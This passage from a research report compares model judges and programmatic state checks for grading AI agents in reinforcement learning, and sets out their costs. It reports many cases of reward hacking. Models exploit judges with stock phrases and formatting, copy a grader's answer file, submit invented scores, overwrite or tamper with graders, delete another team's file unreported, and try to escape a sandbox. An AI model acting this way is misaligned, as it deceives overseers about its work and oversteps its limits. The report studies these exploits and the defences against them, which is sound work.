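Egashira and colleagues planted the errors in their grader, so they knew what the policy might find. Developers who train against an ordinary grader don't know where its flaws are. An agent that can reach a grading program's files may even interfere with the program.

### Answers that only look right

In one of the clearest cases, Zhao and others (not the group behind MUA-RL) trained a model in 2025 against a judge that tended to accept any response that opened as if a solution would follow. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of the model's outputs became a stock opening phrase.

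General-purpose judges had the same weakness. Single symbols and openings of this kind raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Some newer judges resist the known tricks better than these older models. When Lyu and colleagues tried 14 patterns on Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, it accepted essentially one.

Whether a policy comes across such a trick is partly luck. In another experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained a policy on mathematics against the same judge ten times, changing only the random seed. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, within about 170 steps.

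*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a case that researchers found by accident while comparing mixtures of rewards. In one run, GPT-4o graded a small Qwen3 model on a single set of questions. Around step 400, the model's judged accuracy on a different set jumped from about 5% to about 95%. Only 6.7% of the responses marked correct contained the reference answer. That is about 6% of all responses, so real accuracy had hardly changed. The model had learned to format its guesses with headings, bullet points and bold type. Every other model and reward mixture in the experiment looked normal, so those runs did not reveal the flaw.

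A more elaborate reward can have a similar weakness. Systems that answer questions from retrieved documents are often rewarded for faithfulness, the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the documents. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that policies could raise this score by copying sentences from the documents or writing sentences that say too little to be wrong. GRPO then reinforces the copied sentences along with the rest of the answer.

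All the existing training methods in that comparison raised the reward, but two model judges that compared whole answers did not prefer any of the resulting models to the untrained one. A new method scored each sentence separately and gave no credit for sentences that were copied, empty or unsupported. The judges rated its answers better than those from the other methods, but only as good as the untrained model's.

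Policies also learn to claim that their responses meet the judge's criteria. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy did this increasingly often, even when it had left out the derivation or explanation the task asked for, and the judge could give these responses high scores. The researchers then regraded suspicious responses with a prompt that gave no credit for such claims and required a supporting quotation for each criterion. The new prompt caused most of the drop in scores, and checking the quotations lowered them only slightly more. A stricter prompt can therefore remove much of the undeserved credit, but the researchers wrote this one after seeing what the policy had learned.

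An agent can also earn reward by skipping work. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) trained a customer-support agent with a reward for the accuracy and coverage of its replies. Under an early version of that reward, based on F1, the agent nearly stopped consulting the company's knowledge base. The researchers added credit for retrieving the relevant sections, multiplied by the precision of the reply so that retrieval followed by unsupported claims earned little. The agent then retrieved more of the relevant sections and invented slightly less. Comparing final databases would not have revealed the original problem, because lookups don't change the data.

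Adding judges helps less than expected because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that a doubt shared by several judges led the trained model to refuse, and that a jury of judges did not remove the effect. The criteria can also be flawed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes judges that wrongly mark a criterion as met from criteria that favour worse responses even when a strong judge applies them correctly.

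### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues based their ranking of patterns on an audit that a developer can carry out before training:

1. Give the judge each suspicious pattern as the answer to 471 mathematics problems and record how often it accepts.
2. Sample 4,000 responses from the untrained policy and record how often each pattern appears.
3. Multiply the two rates by the number of responses in a training step.

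A pattern's exposure is the expected number of times per step that the judge will reward it at the start of training. Each training step had 256 responses. Suppose one pattern appears in 2% of them and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, while a second appears in 1% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time (these rates are invented). Their exposures are 3.1 and 2.3, so the policy should exploit the first pattern first, even though the judge is more easily fooled by the second.

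After this ranking proved right in the 12 main runs, Lyu and colleagues ran ten more tests and recorded a prediction before each. In four, they blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. The policy found another pattern every time, and they had correctly predicted which one in three of the four runs. In the other six, they fine-tuned the starting policy on small amounts of just two patterns. Each time, the audit correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit and the range of steps in which exploitation would begin.

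The audit also helps explain why a more accurate judge can be worse for training. One judge was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was 93.3% accurate, and policies exploited it in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted two of the known patterns over 60% of the time, while the original model accepted them 13% and 37% of the time.

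Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once most attempts in each group use that pattern, the policy earns more reward by switching to one that the judge accepts even more often. In several runs, a second pattern that had low exposure before training overtook the first in this way.

This kind of audit can find only the tricks that someone thought to include in its list of patterns to test. Here the list came from earlier work on mathematics. A developer of customer-service agents would need a different list, which might include telling a customer without evidence that a refund has gone through.

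### What a program leaves unchecked

Headings and confident phrases don't affect a program that compares data, but an agent can still learn to pass the program's test without doing the task.

Helff and others (2026), as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, studied a checker for logic puzzles. The model sees labelled examples and has to state a general rule that explains the labels. The checker tests only whether the answer gives the right labels, so a model can pass by listing the examples with their labels instead of finding a rule. One trained model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The reward and the true score began to diverge at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 points out of 10.

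Helff and others proposed another test that changes a puzzle's details but keeps its structure, which exposes answers that depend on the particular examples.

#### Why leaky unit tests did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the study in which gaps in unit tests stayed harmless, compared two sets of tests for the same Python problems. The original set had about three tests per problem. The other had about 105 different tests per problem and let far fewer wrong programs through. For each set, the study trained the same small coding model on 250 problems, with five runs of 400 steps. It was preregistered, meaning that its main predictions and analysis were on record before the data existed.

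The 8.37-point rise in training reward barely carried over to held-out problems. The models trained on the better tests scored only 0.20 points higher when graded with the larger set. The upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, within the preregistered margin of 1.5.

Much of the extra reward went to bad code. The study examined all 2,821 responses in the main experiment that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and found real bugs in about 48% of them. But the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and their share was at its long-run level within the first few training steps. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, with no sign of a common trick.

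*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) supports the explanation that such bugs stay harmless because each usually works on only one problem. It found that reward hacking increased with the number of problems on which the same exploit worked. This relationship disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model, so that learning on one problem could not affect the others. Unlike these bugs, listing the examples in the logic puzzles worked on one task after another.

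The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the programs were short. The leaky tests might do more harm over a longer run or with a stronger model, which might find a general way to exploit them that these models could not find.

The study also describes a way to find such flaws before training that takes little compute. It sampled 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and noted which ones passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Problems with more of these solutions tended to be the ones on which the policy later earned more undeserved rewards (a rank correlation of 0.80). Someone training database agents could similarly run the untrained agent on every task and inspect all the database changes in the rollouts that pass.

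#### When the program is the weaker grader

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared several imperfect graders in a setting where the researchers could calculate the true reward for every rollout. Training against an over-lenient, hand-built checker lowered the true reward in every repetition, and a second lenient checker of a different design did more damage. The model judge did no harm, because GRPO learns by comparing rollouts within a group and the judge's errors did not change how the rollouts ranked.

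The result comes from one artificial setting, and judges clearly did serious harm in the experiments on mathematics and question answering. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that replacing a judge with a program makes training safer. A database check that confirms the required changes but ignores extra ones may be similarly lenient.

### A judge for the free text only

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of grader to check a single action. The benchmark has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with apps for email, messages, calendars, shopping and taxis. In one, the agent has to ask colleagues who should order the cab, then order it if nobody replies within three minutes.

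The grader compares the agent's write actions, the calls that change data, with a reference list. It ignores lookups, so the agent can make any number of them. The agent's writes must use the right tools the right number of times. Fields such as identifiers must match exactly, while a model judge decides whether free text, such as a message's wording, is acceptable. The grader also enforces any required order and allows a limited time window for time-dependent actions.

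On 450 human-labelled rollouts, this grader had 99% precision and 95% recall. A judge working alone had 53% precision and 83% recall. The published rates imply that about 310 of the rollouts were failures, and that the judge alone rewarded about 100 of them while the combined grader rewarded only one or two.

That test used a fixed set of rollouts, while a policy in training can search for weaknesses. During training, the agent learned to overload the judge through the free text, and adding a check on the text's style stopped this. The exploit affected the judge's part of the grading, so the exact checks still limited its effect. If a similar grader scored the agent's work on Mei Davis's request, overloading the judge might hide a badly worded message, but it could not make up for a missing return or a refund to the wrong card.

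### Agents that find the answers

Some exploits bypass the task altogether. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models a command line, a Python interpreter and a folder of files, and asked them to do jobs such as searching logs and building data pipelines. A grader outside the agent's sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) recomputed the correct results. A separate program searched the log of each run for six kinds of exploit:

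- using leaked answers or other revealing files;
- tampering with the evaluation;
- skipping required steps or inventing their results;
- exploiting weaknesses in how the grader reads output;
- tailoring the work to visible checks;
- trying to crash the grader or avoid grading.

The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. Each was tested on only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks, so small differences between them mean little.

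In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. It came across the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them. The output was correct, so a check of the output alone would have given it full reward. When Thaman made that file unavailable, the same agent did the work properly.

In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a predictive model and report how well it performed. The visible checker tested only whether a model file existed and whether the reported scores were numbers. The agent read the checker, then submitted invented scores and an empty file. A state check that tests only whether a record exists and has the right fields could be exploited in the same way.

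DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model with R1-Zero but had less reinforcement learning, exploited the tasks in only 0.6% of runs. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the difference. In 72% of the exploits across all models, the agent explicitly justified the shortcut in its written reasoning, often as a sensible way to solve the problem.

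Thaman measured what finished models did when they found a shortcut, but training can also reinforce shortcuts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that graded it. Its early attempts to do so failed and became less common, but it later succeeded. By the end of training, it was hacking the grader in 99.9% of cases and solving 1.2% of the problems. In a similar experiment, models learned to hack the grader in only two of eight runs.

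### Keeping the grader out of reach

The obvious defence is to isolate the grader, so that the agent can't read or change it, its answer key or anything else it relies on. When Thaman tightened access in this way, the share of runs with exploits fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model with a system that tested the agent's finished code in a separate environment, so changes to the agent's own environment could not affect the result. The developers also removed later versions of the software and other files that might reveal the solution. If the code passed, a model judge checked it for signs of reward hacking, and any submission classified as a successful hack received no reward.

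There is some evidence that judges can do this narrower job. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a model judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of reward hacking in programming, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. In Beam's arrangement the judge can only remove a reward, so a policy that fools it still has to pass the tests.

Isolating the test environment matters even without reinforcement learning. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, ran systems in which one model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions to improve its score. Some agents found stored answer keys and passed every test, although their true success rate was 68%. Wahi then sealed off the test environment and added "canary" cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating.

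But sealing the environment doesn't correct a faulty score. In one of Wahi's early systems, the optimising model replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge's replies no longer contained ratings. The evaluation program filled in a default of 3 out of 5. This happened to be closer to the human ratings on average, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken version as an improvement. Nobody had tampered with the evaluation program, but its rule for missing data was badly chosen.

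### From code to databases

Most of the evidence on how policies exploit programs comes from code, unit tests and logic puzzles. The database audits show which faults a check would miss, but they did not involve training a policy to look for them.

Incomplete specifications are a problem in both areas, and the most dangerous gaps are probably those that agents can exploit on many tasks. For example, an agent can pass some τ-bench tasks by staying silent, whereas it gains nothing from making a duplicate payment request in AppWorld.

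Agents might also learn a shortcut like the one in the logic puzzles. Suppose a user asks for an email rule that files newsletters in a folder, but the check covers only where the existing messages end up. An agent could pass by moving those messages itself without creating the rule, and the next newsletter would arrive in the inbox. To prevent this, the check could require the rule itself, or deliver a new message after the agent has finished and test where it goes.

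The danger from write access depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can call only a shop's fifteen tools can't directly access the target state or the checking program. An agent with a command line might be able to, if the grader's files are on the same machine. The grader also needs to keep the first snapshot where the agent can't edit it. It shouldn't treat records the agent can write, such as a note that the customer agreed, as independent evidence.

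Other exploits may be less useful against a database check. A unit test runs code that the agent wrote, so the agent can interfere with the test while it runs, whereas a state check usually just reads rows. Special-casing is also less of a problem when the task is to produce a particular record. A program that outputs memorised answers to three tests may fail on every other input, but an agent that creates the right return for Mei Davis has done most of what she asked. This advantage disappears when the stored result is supposed to come from work that the database does not record, such as a calculation or an identity check.

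### Reward hacking at the leading labs

Large developers train on many kinds of task at once, and their graders have faults too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes several problems from that year. In February, the company threw out three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training because the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks had mentioned a reviewer, but the model wrote these notes on tasks that had not. It had also learned to pile on disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

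By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than its systems could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. Only some of the flagged environments allowed reward hacking, while others had problems such as broken tasks or wrong settings. Automated monitors had already flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

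To see how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. It then tested the model with another language model simulating the result of every tool call, so no real system was at risk. In these tests, the trained model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor the company's public models behaved as badly. Anthropic did not compare environments graded by programs with those graded by judges, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of grader is more likely to lead to this behaviour.

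Some of the newest models cheat very little in outside tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, and the newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%.

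The test counts attempts to fool a scoring program, as well as cases where an agent reaches a goal in a way that undermines it or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. A check that measured only free space would have rewarded the agent, while a full state diff would have shown the deletion.

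These low rates describe finished models, which may have gone through extra training against cheating, so they don't show that the graders used in training have become harder to exploit. In a later post, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking during training becomes harder as models advance. OpenAI has found that partly trained versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward, without special prompting. A model that does this could behave well in a test because it expects cheating to be penalised, and still take a shortcut where it expects no one to check.

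## What each grader costs

Developers pay for a state check mostly before training, when someone builds the software, the data and the answer key. A model judge has to read every rollout, so most of its cost comes during training. Which one is cheaper depends on how many rollouts each task will get, how long they are, and whether the agent needs a copy of the software anyway.

### Building by hand

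Yao and colleagues write that τ-bench trades "slow, careful task annotation for fast, faithful evaluation". They designed the tables, tools and policies by hand and kept them as simple as they could. GPT-4 wrote the code that generated the shop's users and orders, and people fixed its minor bugs. More than 40 trial runs of each retail task then produced over 4,600 conversations. The answer keys took less work because annotators could copy and edit an agent's tool calls.

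Agent-Diff needed more software. Pysklo and colleagues reproduced 108 endpoints (the operations a service offers to other programs): 37 for Google Calendar, 27 for Box, 25 for Slack and 19 for Linear. To save work on the tasks, they had Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro draft the prompts and assertions, and often the starting data. Human reviewers then confirmed that an agent could carry out each task in the replica.

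AppWorld is larger still, with 100,000 lines of code and, according to *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, about 1,800 unit tests. *Position* (2026) lists 457 programming interfaces and 750 tasks, so AppWorld has about 130 lines of code per task.

SemiAnalysis puts the price of a website replica at about $20,000, paid once, and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Someone Barber and Denain interviewed mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a product as complex as Slack. One replica can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 200 tasks, the cheaper replica adds $100 to the cost of each task and the more expensive one adds $1,500. The tasks themselves usually cost between $200 and $2,000, and buyers who want exclusive use pay four to five times as much.

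Only part of this money pays for the state check. An agent graded by a judge still needs an environment to act in, so using a judge saves the cost of a replica only if the agent can practise on the real software or if language models simulate the tools, as in Proxy State-Based Evaluation.

### Building by machine

Wang, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5 generate Agent World Model, and they give the cost of each stage per 100 "samples":

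| Stage | Cost per 100 samples |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | $0.43 |
| Tasks | $0.56 |
| Database design | $3.59 |
| Sample records | $13.75 |
| Tool specifications | $23.74 |
| Application code | $12.81 |
| Checking code | $2.21 |
| Total | $57.09 |

The cost per task depends on what counts as a sample, because each application has ten tasks. The first six stages run once per application, so a sample there is presumably one application, at about 55 cents. The checking code is specific to each task, as Snowflake's *Agent World Model (AWM)* (2026) confirms, so a sample at that stage is probably one task. If it covered all ten, each checking function would cost about 0.22 cents. At GPT-5's list price of $10 per million output tokens, that would buy 220 tokens, even if reading the database cost nothing. A function that queries two databases and reports the differences needs more than that, and GPT-5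 also had to write out its reasoning and the criteria for success and failure.

Each sample of checking code therefore almost certainly corresponds to one task, and a check costs about 2.2 cents. If so, the published total is too low for 100 complete applications, which would cost about $77 ($54.88 plus $22.10 for a thousand checks). The full set of 1,000 applications would cost about $770, less than many single tasks built by people. However, nobody had tested the checks by hand, and most of the applications contained bugs.

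### What one judgement costs

Wang, Xu and colleagues estimate that their GPT-5 judge costs about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 rollouts. That is 0.18 cents per rollout in a full step, and about $173 over 96 steps.

The figure of 0.18 cents looks low. PE Collective's *OpenAI API Pricing* (2026) lists GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens, so 0.18 cents would cover about 1,400 input tokens and no output. The judge has to read its instructions, the transcript, the checking code and the results, then write its reasoning. Discounts or shortened transcripts might explain part of the gap, but the figure isn't reliable enough for a developer to budget on.

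For a current estimate, suppose a judge reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a price that Yotta Labs (2026) dates to September 22, 2026. At that price, one judgement costs 2.5 cents, about 14 times the figure from Wang, Xu and colleagues, and a run of 98,304 rollouts costs about $2,460. The same judgement costs 10 cents at the $8 and $40 that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists, and 12.5 cents with GPT-6 Astra. With GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50, it costs about an eighth of a cent, but a developer would have to test whether Luna judges well enough.

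Judging long rollouts costs much more. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, put the average transcript on advanced training tasks at around 100,000 tokens and expected it to reach half a million within a year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's limit as 922,000 input tokens, so a half-million-token transcript would fit into one request. At the listed rates, judging a transcript of that length and writing a 2,000-token response costs $1.02 with Sol and $5.10 with Astra.

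Screenshots also add to the cost. Suppose a judge like the one Rosset and colleagues built looks through 50 screenshots at 1,500 tokens each, then examines 30 of them again for particular criteria. With 2,000 tokens of output, using Sol would cost about 26 cents.

Each vote after the first costs less, because providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. Sol's rate for this cached input is $0.20 per million tokens, so five votes on the 10,000-token transcript cost 5.3 cents instead of 12.5. Anthropic lets developers combine its cache and batch-processing discounts. But extra votes correct few of a good judge's errors, because it repeats most of them.

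### When a check pays for itself

Let B be the extra cost of building a state check for one task, j the cost of one judgement and s the cost of running the check once. The check becomes cheaper after

N = B ÷ (j − s)

rollouts. Running the check takes a few database queries, so s is close to zero and N is roughly B ÷ j. A machine-written check at 2.2 cents pays for itself after 13 rollouts at the judging cost Wang, Xu and colleagues report, and after a single rollout at 2.5 cents per judgement.

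The table gives rounded values of N for more expensive checks. The $15 check is machine-written, and a person reviews it for 15 minutes at an invented rate of $60 an hour.

| Judge and rollout | Cost per rollout | $15 check | $200 check | $2,000 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, as reported by Wang, Xu and colleagues | $0.0018 | 8,500 | 114,000 | 1,140,000 |
| Sol, 10,000 tokens | $0.025 | 600 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
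| Sol, 10,000 tokens, five votes | $0.053 | 280 | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| Astra, 10,000 tokens | $0.125 | 120 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Sol, screenshots | $0.26 | 58 | 770 | 7,700 |
| Sol, 500,000 tokens | $1.02 | 15 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Astra, 500,000 tokens | $5.10 | 3 | 40 | 390 |

Wang, Xu and colleagues spread up to 98,304 rollouts over 3,315 tasks in their training runs, or about 30 per task. At that rate, even a $15 check is cheaper than the judge only for the half-million-token transcripts. Erdil and colleagues assume five runs of 64 rollouts per task, or 320 rollouts per task in total. The $15 check is then cheaper than the judge in every row except the first two, and the $200 check is cheaper for the very long transcripts. The $2,000 check is never cheaper at that number of rollouts.

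The two right-hand columns make the state check look somewhat too expensive compared with the judge. The market price of a task also covers writing the request and often the starting data, which a judge needs too. Someone also has to write the judge's criteria.

Using a judge costs much more if it also means simulating the tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 8.5 steps per task in Agent World Model. At that length, if a simulated tool reads 5,000 tokens and writes 300 at each step, simulating the tools with Sol would cost about 11 cents per rollout, or $10,900 for 98,304 rollouts. Generating the 526 applications used in training cost about $290, excluding their checks. Wang, Xu and colleagues also trained agents with GPT-5 simulating the tools, and these agents scored lower than those trained on the real applications in all nine comparisons. But the simulated runs had no database to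 check, so the reward may account for some of the difference.

### Review, repairs and lost runs

Reviewing all 10,000 checks in Agent World Model at $15 each would cost $150,000, compared with about $221 for writing them. People who build training tasks told Barber and Denain that quality control was their main bottleneck, and that making a grader robust against reward hacking takes many iterations.

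Models can do some of this review. In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, two judges grade six attempts at each task before training. At 2.5 cents each, those 12 verdicts cost 30 cents, plus the cost of the attempts and any revisions. The developer pays this once per task, whereas a judge that assigns the reward has to grade every rollout.

Wang, Xu and colleagues point out that WebArena, τ²-bench and the coding benchmark SWE-bench all needed revisions after release to correct misjudgements. A model judge needs maintenance too, because its error rates depend on the model behind it and must be measured again against human labels whenever that model changes.

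The number of labels required is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

where p is the expected error rate, e is the acceptable margin, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Measuring a false-positive rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 failed rollouts. If a person needs ten minutes for each, that is 76 hours, or about $4,600 at $60 an hour, before counting the successes that the person also has to read to find those failures. State checks need audits as well. One audit can cover a judge's work on many similar tasks, but a separately written check for each task can have its own mistakes.

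Neither grader has to slow training down much. Wang, Xu and colleagues ran the judge in the background while the system collected the next batch of rollouts, and reported negligible delay. Starting the applications and copying their databases was a bottleneck, so the team prepared the next batch's copies during each update. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, a single server can run thousands of these applications at once. One simple program ended rollouts at the first badly formed tool call, which cut the average rollout time by about 27%. A judge that operates the software to gather evidence is harder to run in the background, because it occupies the agent's copy after the rollout ends.

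A bad reward can cost more than either grader. Erdil and colleagues price the rollouts for one task at 64 × 500,000 tokens × $15 per million, or $480 per run and $2,400 over five runs. If one in ten of 1,000 tasks has a badly flawed grader, $48,000 of each run's cost is for misleading rollouts. Erdil and colleagues sell training tasks, so they have an interest in high estimates, and they use Grok 4's retail price. The loss is far smaller with cheaper models and shorter tasks. The nine models in Agent-Diff cost between 1 and 22 cents per rollout, so 64 rollouts would cost at most about $14. For most of those models, a 2.5-cent judgement would cost a large fraction of the rollout it grades, or more than the rollout itself.

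*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* showed experimentally that running more rollouts doesn't reliably repair the damage. Developers may also have to discard completed training, as Anthropic did with three days of work on Claude Mythos Preview.
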